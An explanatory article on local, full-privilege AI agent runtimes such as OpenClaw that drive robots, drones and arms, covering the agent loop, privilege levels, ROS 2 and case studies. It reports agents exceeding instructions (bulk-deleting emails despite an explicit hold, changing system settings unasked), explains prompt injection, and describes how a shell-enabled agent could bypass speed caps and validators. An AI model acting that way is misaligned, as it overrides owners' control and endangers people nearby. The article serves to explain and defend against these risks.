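# Local AI agents with full system access that control physical machines: uses, security risks and safeguards

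## What is a full-privilege agent runtime, and how does it move a machine?

An agent runtime is a program that lets a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, act on a computer as well as write text. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and the runtime carries it out and returns the result. A model that works towards a goal in this way is an AI agent. A runtime has full privilege when it has all the rights of the user's account, or of the computer's administrator, with no narrower limit set for the task. The best-known runtime used this way is OpenClaw, a free, open-source program released in November 2025. Its users talk to it mostly through ordinary chat apps, and some have connected it to robots, drones, printers and laboratory instruments.

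An illustrative example is a small indoor robot with two driven wheels 10 centimetres across, a camera and an on-board Linux computer. The computer runs OpenClaw and connects by USB cable to a motor board, a circuit with its own small processor that powers the wheels. The owner communicates with the robot through a chat app on a phone. It normally drives at 0.2 metres per second, well below walking pace, though its motors can drive it at up to 1 metre per second.

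### The agent loop

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, borrow a one-line definition from the programmer Simon Willison: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any action that the runtime offers the model, such as searching the web, running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or sending a speed to a robot. The loop runs like this:

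1. The runtime waits for an event: a chat message, a signal from another program or a timer.
2. It gathers the recent conversation, any relevant stored notes and the descriptions of the available tools, and builds standing instructions for the model from them. These instructions and the user's request start a message list.
3. The runtime sends the whole list to the model and adds the model's output to the end.
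4. If that output is a tool call, meaning a structured request with a tool's name and its inputs, the runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the list and goes back to the model.
5. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the number of rounds reaches a maximum. The runtime then sends the user a reply.

The model only turns text into more text. Ordinary code then runs the tools that change files or turn wheels, and a check at that point works on any output the model produces, sensible or not. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the runtime compares each call with the tool's schema, a formal description of the inputs it accepts, and add-on code can block a call before it runs. A schema mainly catches malformed requests. If it only requires a number of metres, a call for 100 metres passes just as a call for 1 metre does.

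Everything in the loop goes into the same message list, including the owner's request, the standing instructions, the text of a web page and the output of the last command. This shared list makes prompt injection possible. An operating system gives each program its own memory, so one program cannot normally write into another's. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate separation of this kind between tools in the four runtimes they examined, which included OpenClaw.

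Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) describes the indirect form, in which the instructions are in a web page, document, email or tool output and the agent treats them as part of its task.

### OpenClaw and its parts

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the software on November 24, 2025, under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. It became Moltbot on January 27, after Anthropic, which makes Claude, complained about the trademark. Three days later it became OpenClaw. In February Steinberger announced a move to OpenAI and plans for a non-profit foundation to look after the project.

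OpenClaw grew very fast. By May 2026, more than 360,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub had starred it, making it the sixth most-starred project there, according to Pirch and colleagues. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure attention rather than installations. For version 2.0, released on August 30, 2026, OpenClaw's team counted 933 contributors and over 16,000 merged code changes, about half of all the changes the project had ever accepted. Much of the work simplified installation. New users can now start from an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription and finish the set-up by talking to the agent, so running a full-privilege agent takes less technical knowledge than it did.

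The gateway, a service that runs all the time, is the central part of the runtime. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* specifies one gateway per computer, which holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and other chat services. By default, the gateway accepts direct connections only from the computer it runs on, and new devices elsewhere need approval. The operating system can restart the gateway automatically if it stops, so the agent on the robot can come back after a crash or a reboot without anyone starting it.

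The built-in tools include shell commands, file tools, web search, a browser, messaging and timers. The owner can allow or forbid each by name, but another tool may still be able to do what a forbidden one did. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* warns that forbidding the file-writing tools does not make the agent read-only while the shell tool stays available, because shell commands can also write files. Similarly, an agent without a "drive" tool can still run the motors through the shell, though less conveniently.

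Skills are installable folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach the agent a task. Marketplaces offer over a million of them. Pirch and colleagues point out that a skill generally only describes how to reach a goal and the model chooses the tool calls at run time, so the same skill can lead to different calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the conversation. A driving skill that worked once may produce a different command the next time.

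Stored memory is plain text on disk. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* lists a file for the user's preferences and one for long-term facts, which the runtime loads at the start of each session, along with dated daily notes. The overview also states that memory "does not enforce policy". If the owner tells the robot never to exceed 0.2 metres per second and the agent saves a note of it, the note is only more text in the model's input, and the motors can still drive the robot at 1 metre per second.

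The runtime can also start the loop without a message from anyone, either through tasks that users schedule or through a recurring wake-up called the heartbeat. In the May 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some Anthropic logins. Each heartbeat is a full turn of the agent, and heartbeats run day and night unless the owner sets active hours. The default message directs the model to a checklist file if one exists. If the file is missing, the turn still takes place and the model works out what, if anything, to do. At night, a chat assistant might at worst send a strange message, but an agent that controls a robot still has access to its driving tools.

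Other devices, which OpenClaw calls nodes, can attach to the gateway. They can be phones, Macs or computers without a screen. OpenClaw's *Nodes*, also from May 2026, covers cameras, location and running commands on another machine. The owner must approve each device, the device must declare the commands it offers, and the gateway's policy must allow them. Taking a photo requires a separate permission. The robot's owner could instead run the gateway on a laptop and attach the robot's computer as a node that keeps its own list of permitted commands.

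### Levels of privilege

On Linux, every program runs under a user account. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks that account against the permissions on a file or device before letting the program open it.

An ordinary user account can read and change its owner's files, start programs, open network connections and use the devices that the administrator has opened to it. The robot's account needs access to the USB port to drive the robot, and the same account may hold the owner's chat login, saved passwords and the keys to paid online services. An agent running under that account can therefore move the wheels and read the passwords without administrator rights.

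The administrator account, called root on Linux, passes nearly all of the kernel's permission checks. A program running as root can install software, replace drivers, stop any other program, switch off the firewall and alter the logs that record what it did.

The sudo command sits between these two. It lets an account on an approved list run a single command as administrator, normally after the person types a password. Pirch and colleagues cite sudo as a classic way to raise rights for one job without granting them permanently. Some owners switch the password off for convenience. This defeats sudo's purpose for an agent, because any program in the account, including the runtime, can then act as administrator at any time without a person involved.

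A runtime that inherits its user's rights has them for every task, whether or not the task needs them. A program can instead be given only the rights its task needs, as when a phone app asks for the camera and gets the camera but not the contacts. Pirch and colleagues give the example of a weather skill, which doesn't need access to private email. On the robot, a driving program limited in this way would have access only to the USB port, so an attacker who took it over could crash the robot into a wall but could not empty the owner's mailbox. With inherited rights, the attacker could do both, because the kernel checks only which account a command comes from. It treats a command that the owner types the same as one that a model proposes after reading a web page.

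An OpenClaw agent normally inherits its owner's access to the computer. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, commands run on the host computer by default without an approval prompt. A sandbox, which limits the files, network and devices a program can reach, is a separate, optional setting. The developers say the default is intentional and suits a single trusted operator. They also say that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority. If the owner adds the robot to a family group chat and lets it answer everybody, each member in effect has the owner's account on the robot's computer. The developers advise deciding first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and then assuming that someone can manipulate the model.

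### Cloud agents and networks that drive motors

Many agents run on a provider's computers instead of the user's. Walt Powell, a security executive at the IT company CDW, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* that managed business platforms come with company logins, central logging and a curated set of connections to other services, while OpenClaw inherits whatever rules its host computer has. A personal robot's computer usually has very few. A cloud agent also has no direct USB connection to the machine, so before it can move anything, someone has to build a network interface and decide which commands it accepts.

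"Local" describes where the agent's actions happen, though the model may run elsewhere. OpenClaw works with models on the user's own hardware and with commercial models over the internet. A small robot will usually depend on a commercial model because its own computer is too weak to run a large model at a useful speed. The text of each conversation and any camera image the agent processes then leave the house, even though the runtime stays on the local machine.

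A full-privilege agent also differs from a neural network that drives motors directly. Such networks, often called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and an instruction and output joint or wheel movements many times a second. They have no shell, files or chat account unless somebody adds them, so they can move a machine badly but cannot install software. An agent acts more slowly, through commands that a person or a program can read before they run, so its actions are easier to check one at a time. An agent can also call a motor network as a tool.

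### ROS 2 and the controller underneath

Between the agent and the wheels there is usually more software. ROS 2, short for Robot Operating System 2, is a widely used set of libraries through which the separate programs of a robot exchange data and commands. (It is not an operating system, and ROS 2 developers also call these programs nodes, which have nothing to do with OpenClaw's.) The programs communicate in three ways:

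- A topic is a named channel. One program publishes messages to it and any number of others listen, with no reply. Cameras publish images this way, and speed commands usually travel the same way.
- A service is a question with one answer, suited to quick jobs such as resetting a distance counter.
- An action is a longer job with a goal, progress reports and a result, and the program that asked for it can cancel it halfway. "Drive to the kitchen" would be an action.

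A speed command for a wheeled robot contains a forward speed *v* and a turning rate *ω*. A driver program converts these into rotation speeds for the left wheel, (*v* − *ωb*/2)/*r*, and the right wheel, (*v* + *ωb*/2)/*r*, where *b* is the distance between the wheels and *r* is their radius. With ROS 2's default settings, the driver accepts any well-formed speed command from any program that can reach the topic carrying these commands.

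The low-level controller on the example robot is a short program on the motor board. Perhaps a hundred times a second, it measures how fast each wheel is turning, compares this with the requested speed and adjusts the power. At the robot's indoor speed of 0.2 metres per second, it moves 2 millimetres between corrections. If it had to wait three seconds for a language model's reply, it would roll 60 centimetres, or 3 metres at the motors' full speed. The delay could also be much longer, because OpenClaw by default waits up to 120 seconds for an unresponsive cloud model before giving up. In that time the robot could travel 24 metres even at its indoor speed.

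A language model therefore cannot run inside a fast control loop. A workable division is for the model to set goals and for ordinary code to carry them out and stop the machine when they are reached. If the agent sends "forward at 0.2" and is due to send "stop" five seconds later, the robot keeps going if the second command is late. If the agent instead sends "drive one metre" to a program that measures distance, the program stops the wheels after one metre, however slow the model is.

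### From chat message to wheels

The owner types "move forward one metre". Between the phone and the wheels the request passes eight places where a check could sit.

1. The chat service delivers the message to the gateway, which can compare the sender with a list of approved people and drop anything from a stranger.
2. The runtime adds the tool descriptions, the driving skill and the stored notes. Text of doubtful origin can stay out at this stage. OpenClaw already excludes memory files that it has recorded as untrusted.
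3. The model proposes a tool call: distance 1.0, speed 0.2. Its training and instructions may lead it to refuse a dangerous request or to ask a question first, but an attacker's text can work on the model too, so this is the least dependable check of the eight.
4. The runtime receives the call. Before running it, a validator, meaning ordinary code outside the model, can compare the numbers with the robot's limits and block a speed of 1.0, or the runtime can ask the owner to confirm.
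5. The operating system starts the tool as a process. Account permissions and any sandbox determine which files, networks and devices that process can open.
6. Through ROS 2, the tool sends a one-metre goal to a driving program, which publishes speeds until the robot has covered the distance. Another program on the same path can cap those speeds, or replace them with zero when a sensor detects an obstacle.
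7. The driver works out 4 radians per second for each wheel and sends this over USB. The motor board can enforce its own top speed, and can stop the wheels if no fresh command arrives within, say, half a second.
8. Power flows to the motors for five seconds and each wheel makes about 3.2 turns. A physical emergency stop can cut that power at any moment.

The result then travels back to the owner. The board sends the number of wheel turns to the driving program, which converts it to a distance of one metre. The runtime adds this to the message list, and the owner reads that the robot has moved. The report can be wrong even without an attack. If the wheels slipped on a rug, they turned 3.2 times without moving the robot, and only a second source, such as the camera, would reveal the error.

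A well-behaved agent follows this path because its tools and skills are set up to use it, but full privilege lets the agent bypass it. With the shell tool, it can publish a speed directly to the topic, which skips the program that measures distance, or write to the USB port, which skips ROS 2 and every speed cap in it. With passwordless administrator rights, it could also edit the validator or, on a board that accepts new firmware over USB, remove the board's own limits. A hand-operated switch in the motors' power line, with no software in between, would still stop the motors.

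## Why give the agent the whole computer?

Most owners give an agent full access so that it can do jobs like installing a missing driver, but the same access also lets it bypass a speed cap. When the small wheeled robot is new, Linux has to recognise its motor board, and the robot's account needs permission to open the USB port. The driver has to use the same message format as the board's firmware, which is the software stored on the board. Someone also has to find out how many sensor counts make up one turn of a wheel, and whether a positive speed drives both wheels forwards. Most of these details would be different with another make of board.

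A fixed list of commands such as "drive", "turn" and "take a photo" helps only after someone has done this work, and it covers only what its author foresaw. If a firmware update changes the format of the board's replies, "drive" stops working and no other command can fix it. An agent with a shell can read the error message, find the manual and correct the driver, then test the fix by briefly spinning one wheel and comparing the encoder count with the expected value.

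Owners also want to use their machines in ways that manufacturers never planned. Sammy Azdoufal, who heads AI at a property management company, wanted to steer a DJI robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write an app for it. The app connected, but Sims reports in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices* that DJI's servers checked permissions badly and gave it access to about 6,700 devices in 24 countries. Azdoufal told DJI, which fixed the flaw. An agent that works out an interface for itself may gain access to more than its owner intended.

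### From choosing skills to writing programs

The idea of letting a language model program a robot is older than agent runtimes. In *Code as Policies* (2022), Google's robotics group gave a code-writing model a few example commands, each followed by a matching program, and then a new command. The model wrote a program for it by recombining the functions that operate the robot and interpret its camera images. If the program called a function that did not exist yet, the model wrote it too. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) credits this work with moving models from selecting predefined skills to writing whole programs.

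Programs can contain conditions and loops. The instruction "Drive towards the chair until it is half a metre away, then turn to the door" requires repeated distance measurements and a rule for stopping. With only "drive" and "turn" commands, the agent would have to guess the distance or go back to the model after every short move.

Early demonstrations did not show how much of the success was due to the model and how much to the people who wrote the functions. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by testing 12 models on seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, inserting a peg and passing an object from one arm to the other. In some conditions the models had convenient ready-made functions, while in others they had only the basic ones a robot programmer would use, such as finding an object in an image or calculating joint angles. Success rose steadily as the functions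 became more convenient. With only the basic functions and a single attempt, no model matched the programs written by seven of the researchers, which succeeded 88.5% of the time after debugging.

The models did better when they could see their programs' output and error messages and try again. Written descriptions of what had changed in the scene also improved results, but putting camera images directly into the conversation made them worse. With basic functions, several attempts and these descriptions, Gemini-3-Pro did better than with ready-made functions and one attempt. Fu and colleagues then added a library of nine helper functions, collected from successful programs, and had several models draft each solution. This system matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. Repeated testing and repair can therefore replace much of the designer's preparation.

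These figures are already old. The system from CaP-X succeeded 12% to 26% of the time on parts of LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated household tasks with changed positions and instructions. *CaPtain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2026, GPT-6 Astra with a coding set-up was succeeding in 94.0% of LIBERO-PRO attempts.

The programs in CaP-X ran in a Python sandbox with functions for seeing and moving. CaP-X is therefore evidence for letting an agent write code, which requires less access than controlling the whole computer. The stronger evidence for broad access comes from the work done before such a benchmark, when the robot is not yet connected.

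### Connecting to a robot for the first time

In August 2025 Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, but only one team could use Claude. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes three stages in which the teams had to bring back a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's hand controller, then with their own control program, and finally with a program that found and fetched the ball without anyone steering. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. The Claude team took about half as long on the tasks that both completed.

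Claude gave its team the largest advantage in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to do this, and some of the information online is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, discarded the easiest method and still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave them a hint. One member kept working on the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and got usable data from it only near the end of the day. Once they had the video feed, however, this team was faster than the Claude team at writing a control program and working out the robot's position.

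The Claude team's robot nearly ran into the other team. Its operators had told it to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, but the next table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off. The Claude team had miscalculated, and the program ran as instructed.

Before the first phase, Anthropic had also checked whether its best model of the time, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the work alone. It got stuck on the connection. Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (second *Project Fetch* report, 2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code three times on the programming tasks. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds, against 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. With a fifth task, detecting the ball, the model's average rose to 12 minutes 7 seconds and the Claude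 team's total to 264 minutes. The model wrote 1,045 lines of code, much of which worked at the first attempt. The team without Claude had written 1,136 lines and the team with Claude 10,309.

Opus 4.7 did not fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the start, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to get it there. People who steer by hand see the ball drift and correct the next push, but the model's programs made these corrections poorly. The robot was capable of the task, since an Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience programmed it to do the whole thing.

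In this second phase, a person still plugged the laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved commands and approved the move to the next task. The speed therefore came from an agent with a shell and a person approving its actions, so it is not evidence for removing that approval. The evidence is also limited to three trials on one robot. The Go2 is widely sold and has a lot of documentation online, some of it good. A laboratory instrument with a lost manual could be much harder for an agent to control.

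### Two owners' accounts

Setting up an agent at home involves more miscellaneous tasks than a company's experiment. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026) describes a researcher installing OpenClaw on a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact Nvidia computer often used in robots, to help with work on a small robot called Reachy Mini. The researcher's first instruction was "set yourself up". The agent searched forums for a way to make PyTorch, a machine-learning library, work with the Jetson's graphics processor. It also found that the built-in storage was too small and listed compatible drives to buy.

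Two days later the researcher plugged in a new drive. The agent found it, mounted it and, without being asked, set the computer to mount it at every start. Linux normally reserves such changes for the administrator, so an agent with only an ordinary account would have had to stop and ask. The operating system also needed an upgrade, but the agent could only explain how to do it. The researcher had to install the new system from an old laptop, searching for commands by hand.

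Rob Bercik had been a software developer for 25 years but had no background in robotics when he bought a small robot arm for $415 and a $50 webcam. He already had an eight-year-old Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Bercik (2026), *Getting out of the way*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex installed the arm's control software, built a web page for the cameras and wrote code that cuts power to the motors when they overload. Then the data link began to drop whenever the motors moved. Bercik and the agent found bugs in the code and a power supply too weak to drive all the motors at once. They moved one motor at a time until a new power supply arrived.

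Bercik then used up his weekly Codex allowance and switched to Claude Fable 5.1. The plan was to map the table with printed markers and calculate each movement, but the arm kept missing. On the way to his daughter's volleyball practice, he suggested lowering the gripper until it met resistance and recording that position as the height of the table. Claude wrote and tested this while he was away. When he returned and asked Claude to grip a block, the arm pressed on the table almost hard enough to pull itself out of its clamps. It stopped before anything broke, and Claude changed the software without further instructions.

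That night Bercik told Claude that the table would stay clear, that it need not ask before continuing, and that three blocks should end up inside a taped area. In the morning the blocks were inside the area. He had arranged no way of reviewing the night's work, so the evidence is a single success without a proper record. Still, the account shows that a fixed command list would not have included finding the table by touch, because Bercik thought of that only after the first method had failed.

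### Programs that fly

A drone allows less time for such experiments. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested whether models could make a small drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, which builds tests of AI agents, divided the job into five sub-tasks and turned them into a simulated benchmark called Drone-Bench:

- *Reconstruct*: turn videos of the office into a three-dimensional model and an obstacle map.
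- *Localize*: match the drone's current camera view to a place on that map.
- *Navigate*: plan a path between rooms and fly it, correcting for imprecise controls.
- *Detect*: find the person in the video from a photograph of their face.
- *Follow*: keep the person in the centre of the picture at a steady distance.

The models write the programs for each of these, and the programs fly the drone. A commenter in *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, an online discussion of the benchmark, wondered whether this was too structured. Andon Labs answered that it had tried having the model choose each move, such as three metres forward or a turn of 25 degrees, but the models were very bad at this and the drone was too slow to follow anyone.

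Andon Labs compared 15 models from three developers with programs that its staff had written with the help of coding agents. Claude Fable 5 did best, outperforming these programs on every sub-task except reconstruction, where the best result by any model was about 47% of the reference score. On the real drone, Fable 5 detected and followed a person noticeably better than the reference program. It could not fly between rooms, because errors in the reconstruction caused errors in localization and navigation. In one flight, it steered the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

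The scores also depend on whether one takes the best run or the average. Models reached the standard on four sub-tasks in the best of ten simulated runs, but on average over the runs, Fable 5 reached it on three. Anthropic and Andon Labs estimate that models take about six months to go from doing something once to doing it consistently, and they expect pressure to remove human oversight as that gap closes. They tested slow flight in one office with few people, so the results do not carry over to a crowded street.

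Some of Fable 5's methods would be hard to put on a command list. It used the lines between the floor tiles to work out the tilt of the simulated drone's camera to within four degrees. In another run, it built its own rough simulation and caught simple bugs before submitting the code. It did this work before the program flew. Similarly, in *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), a model wrote all the code for a control station before people used it to fly a real drone. The station runs on the drone itself and provides maps, flight data and mission planning on a web page.

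### How much of the body should the model control?

Access to a machine comes in levels, just as access to a computer does. At the lowest level, the model sets the turning force of each motor. At higher levels, it can write a controller program, train a small neural network to control the machine, or send simple directions to a network someone else trained. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on simple physics problems, a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid.

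The models Berman and colleagues tested were too slow to control a walking robot's joints directly in real time. Balancing takes about 83 corrections a second, and the models managed one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while each model worked, so the results show the best case. Even then, models that controlled the four-legged robot's joints directly mostly failed, but several of them wrote Python controllers that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds. No model got the humanoid up from the floor.

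Models that controlled a robot arm directly completed between 0% and 5.5% of household tasks, depending on the model. Every model did far better when a trained vision-language-action network proposed movements that the model could accept, change or replace. The network alone did better still on these familiar tasks, because the models changed or replaced its movements too often. On three new tasks that the network could not do, the strongest models had some successes.

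Better measurements may help a robot in operation more than broader permissions on its computer. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor they could place on the camera picture to learn which object was there and how far away it was. With it, Claude Mythos Preview went from 6% to 32% on ten of the tasks. For the walking robot, a compass helped more than most of the extra views they tried.

In tests on a real Go2, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a small bin as out of the way because it lay left of a mark on the picture. The robot walked into it, caught a leg and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot charging at its target's reflection in a glass door, and the researchers stopped it in time. Both models were only sending directions to a trained walking controller, but the short command list gave no protection against mistakes about where things were.

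Direct control has improved quickly since those tests. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra choose each position of a simulated robot's grippers in 42 tasks. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, ahead of all 40 specially trained systems on the public ranking, whose best score was 19.3%. It did well when the main difficulty was understanding the instruction, but poorly when the task required precision. For example, it built a tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best trained system. In a smaller trial on real robot arms, its unsafe movements damaged equipment.

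In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had nine models control a real two-armed robot in six tasks, such as stacking bowls and storing objects in a safe. The strongest models averaged 45% to 48%, mostly for completing part of a task within the limit of 40 actions. Scores doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, though four months is a short period for judging a trend.

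Both studies gave the model very few tools. Zhang and colleagues provided one to move the grippers and one to give up. Leet and colleagues provided one to move, one to declare the task done and one to give up. Ordinary code kept each requested position within the arms' limits and capped the distance of a single move. So a model can operate a robot moderately well without a shell.

Code may still help while the robot works. Leet and colleagues describe an experiment by Jia and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra could either send positions to the same make of arm or write and run Python programs that did so. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups, but this took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. The two studies used different tasks, so the gap between their results does not measure how much the programming helped.

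### Set-up and running

In these accounts, most of the work that needed broad access took place before the machine did its job. The table sorts the gains by what access they need and when.

| Job | Access | When |
|---|---|---|
| Install drivers, mount disks, open the USB port to an account | Administrator rights, briefly | Set-up |
| Read manuals and forum posts | The internet | Set-up |
| Write and test control code | A project folder and the machine's port | Set-up, and after a fault |
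| Calibrate | Small test movements and a settings file | Set-up, then at intervals |
| Choose the next goal or movement | A few motion commands and the sensors | Running |
| Write a short program for a new request | The same commands in a restricted Python session | Running |
| Repair an unforeseen fault | A shell, sometimes administrator rights | A return to set-up |

Fan and colleagues have built a working version of the restricted Python session. It gives a model 22 basic functions for seeing, measuring and moving, plus one to finish, and the model combines them into programs with loops and retries. For each movement, separate code checks whether the arm would hit itself and monitors the force, stopping at first contact unless the program has selected a mode that tolerates load. The model decides where and how to grip, rather than leaving that to a ready-made "grasp" command. An agent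 can therefore write new programs, which is the main thing a fixed command list doesn't allow, without being free to change the computer.

Speed is another reason to move from broad access to a fixed list of actions. At the MIT Media Lab, Cyrus Clarke ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini connected to a table-like display of 900 motorised pins, and gave the agent the display's code with no set task. When a colleague asked for particular pieces, each took 30 to 45 seconds because the model had to write a new program every time, as the Vietnamese news site Soha reports in *Nhà khoa học MIT phát triển AI OpenClaw với cơ thể*. The agent then proposed turning what it had made with broad access into a fixed library of finished movements that it could call immediately.

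The best argument for leaving the access in place is that the agent may need it to fix a fault nobody foresaw. If Bercik's data link had failed at three in the morning, an agent without a shell could only have reported the failure and waited for him to wake up. A hobby arm would just lose a night's work, but a machine at a remote site might need someone to travel a long way to fix it. However, a fault is also a bad time for an agent to control both the motors and the whole computer. The owner can let it stop the machine, report the problem and ask for wider rights for one repair, which keeps most of the benefit but adds a delay.

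The boundary is less clear for agents that keep improving the control program. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), an overview of language models in robotics, describes one such system, called ENPIRE. Its coding agents repeatedly reset a real scene, run a control network, check the result and refine the network, so set-up never quite ends. The agents need to change and run the network, but for this work they don't need access to the owner's mailbox or the power to replace the operating system.

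Set-up has its own dangers because testing and calibration move the machine. Bercik's gripper pressed into the table while Claude was still working on the method, and the Project Fetch robot headed for the other team during development. Withdrawing the agent's rights afterwards also leaves in place any mistakes it made, such as a wrong speed limit in a driver. A program can run without an error message and still make the machine push too hard. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) traces the basic difficulty to the step from exact code to physical movement, which depends on calibration, contact and the shape of the robot.

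The case for full privileges is therefore strong during the hours it takes to get unfamiliar hardware working, but much weaker during the months the hardware then runs. By default, an OpenClaw agent keeps its owner's rights throughout both periods, until the owner changes the settings.

### Local runtime, distant model

Owners have other reasons to want the agent on their own computer, mainly quick reactions, privacy and independence from the internet. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes a typical arrangement, in which the program runs on a Mac mini that stays on day and night but uses Claude or ChatGPT as its model. Because those models run on remote servers, this arrangement provides each benefit only in part.

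Ordinary code on the robot reacts quickly, but the model's decisions are slow wherever the runtime is. A trip to a data centre and back usually takes a fraction of a second, while the models in Berman and colleagues' tests took several seconds to produce one action. Most of the delay is therefore computing time, and moving the same model closer to the robot would save very little of it. The model can also have a great deal of text to process. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports that direct control used 1.132 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, for 50 simulated tasks, or about 23 million per task. Sharing the work with a trained network reduced this to about 12 million per task.

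A cloud model's provider receives whatever the model reads, so only data that local programs handle by themselves stays private. For example, the Hugging Face researcher's agent first used OpenAI's service to transcribe voice messages. When the researcher asked for something cheaper, the agent installed a transcription program on the Jetson. The recordings then stayed at home, but the text still went to Claude with the rest of the conversation. Camera pictures can also stay at home if only a local obstacle detector uses them.

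If the Wi-Fi fails while the wheeled robot is driving one metre, the program that measures distance still finishes the metre, but the agent can do nothing more until the connection returns. An account limit also stops the agent. Bercik's Codex allowance ran out during set-up, and the Hugging Face researcher spent over $400 on Claude in one week. Control code written during set-up keeps working when the agent is cut off, which is another reason to have the agent write programs rather than steer the machine itself.

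A model on the owner's hardware would fulfil all three promises if it were good enough. TweakTown's *OpenClaw* tested the runtime with a local model on a small computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, and stressed that the model must be powerful enough to produce correct tool calls. *I asked OpenClaw to build an air quality monitor* reported that speed and quality fall noticeably on modest hardware without a graphics processor. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* found that small open models navigated a drone well but often broke the required command format or failed to end the task.

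Training can fix much of this. Fan and colleagues started with an open model of four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is small by current standards. The model completed none of the test tasks at first, but after practice with the 22 functions it completed 73.8% of the tasks and also worked on a real robot arm. Tasks with two arms or an unfamiliar arm remained difficult, with success rates of 22.6% and 0.8% on two further benchmarks. The system also needs computing power for two separate vision models.

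That training was possible because the set of functions stayed the same. A model small enough to run on the robot will therefore probably do best with a short, stable list of commands. A large model in the cloud is still better suited to open-ended work with drivers and manuals. An owner who wants the robot to work offline has good reason to use the large model during set-up and disconnect it afterwards.

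## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

An agent with its owner's rights can do damage simply by getting an ordinary request wrong. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, call this harmful misoperation: the agent turns a vague or partly observed goal into steps that its user never intended and can't reverse. Suppose the owner of the small wheeled robot asks it to see whether the back door is shut. The errand can go wrong in four ways:

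- The agent misreads the request and drives to the wrong door.
- It finds the right door open and, without being asked, pushes it shut with the robot.
- A speed cap or a locked setting gets in its way, and it finds a way round.
- It misjudges the scene and takes a glass door for an open one.

### A request with two meanings

*Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of an agent on Mobipick, a wheeled robot with a camera at the end of its one arm, in a room with three tables. The agent ran on OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since overtaken. At each step it chose one of eight actions, such as navigate, perceive, pick or place, and conventional robot software worked out the movement. It could also request a text summary of the scene and check for unexpected events, but it had no shell and could not control the motors directly. A second model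 read the log and told the agent to continue if it had only talked about a task it could have done.

In one experiment, a user asked the agent to pick "any tool I can use to screw with" from a table with a screwdriver and a power drill on it. The agent's instructions described the screwdriver as harder to grip because of its size, but the agent chose it because it was lighter. The planned movement would have driven the arm into the table, so the user pressed the emergency stop.

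The agent then checked for events, found that the arm could no longer move and waited. When the user released the stop, the agent went back to picking up the screwdriver and switched to the drill only after the user asked for it. The emergency stop had halted the arm without changing the agent's plan, so someone who releases a stop without correcting the agent may see the same movement again.

Requests can also leave out a number. Lima and colleagues ran the same system in simulation on Valdemar, a crop-monitoring robot that had to return to recharge when its battery ran low. Nobody had specified how full the battery should be, and the agent typically chose 80%, 90% or 100% in different runs. That hardly matters for a battery, but an unspecified speed or gripping force could vary in the same way. The study's seven experiments were demonstrations without success rates, so they show that such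 errors happen but not how often.

### More than the owner asked

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". By her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent then began deleting emails in bulk. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200, after working well for weeks on a small test inbox.

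Yue attributed this to compaction, in which the runtime replaces older messages with a summary when the list grows too long for the model to take in. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, unlike the test inbox, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent still had the task of tidying the inbox but not the condition she had attached to it.

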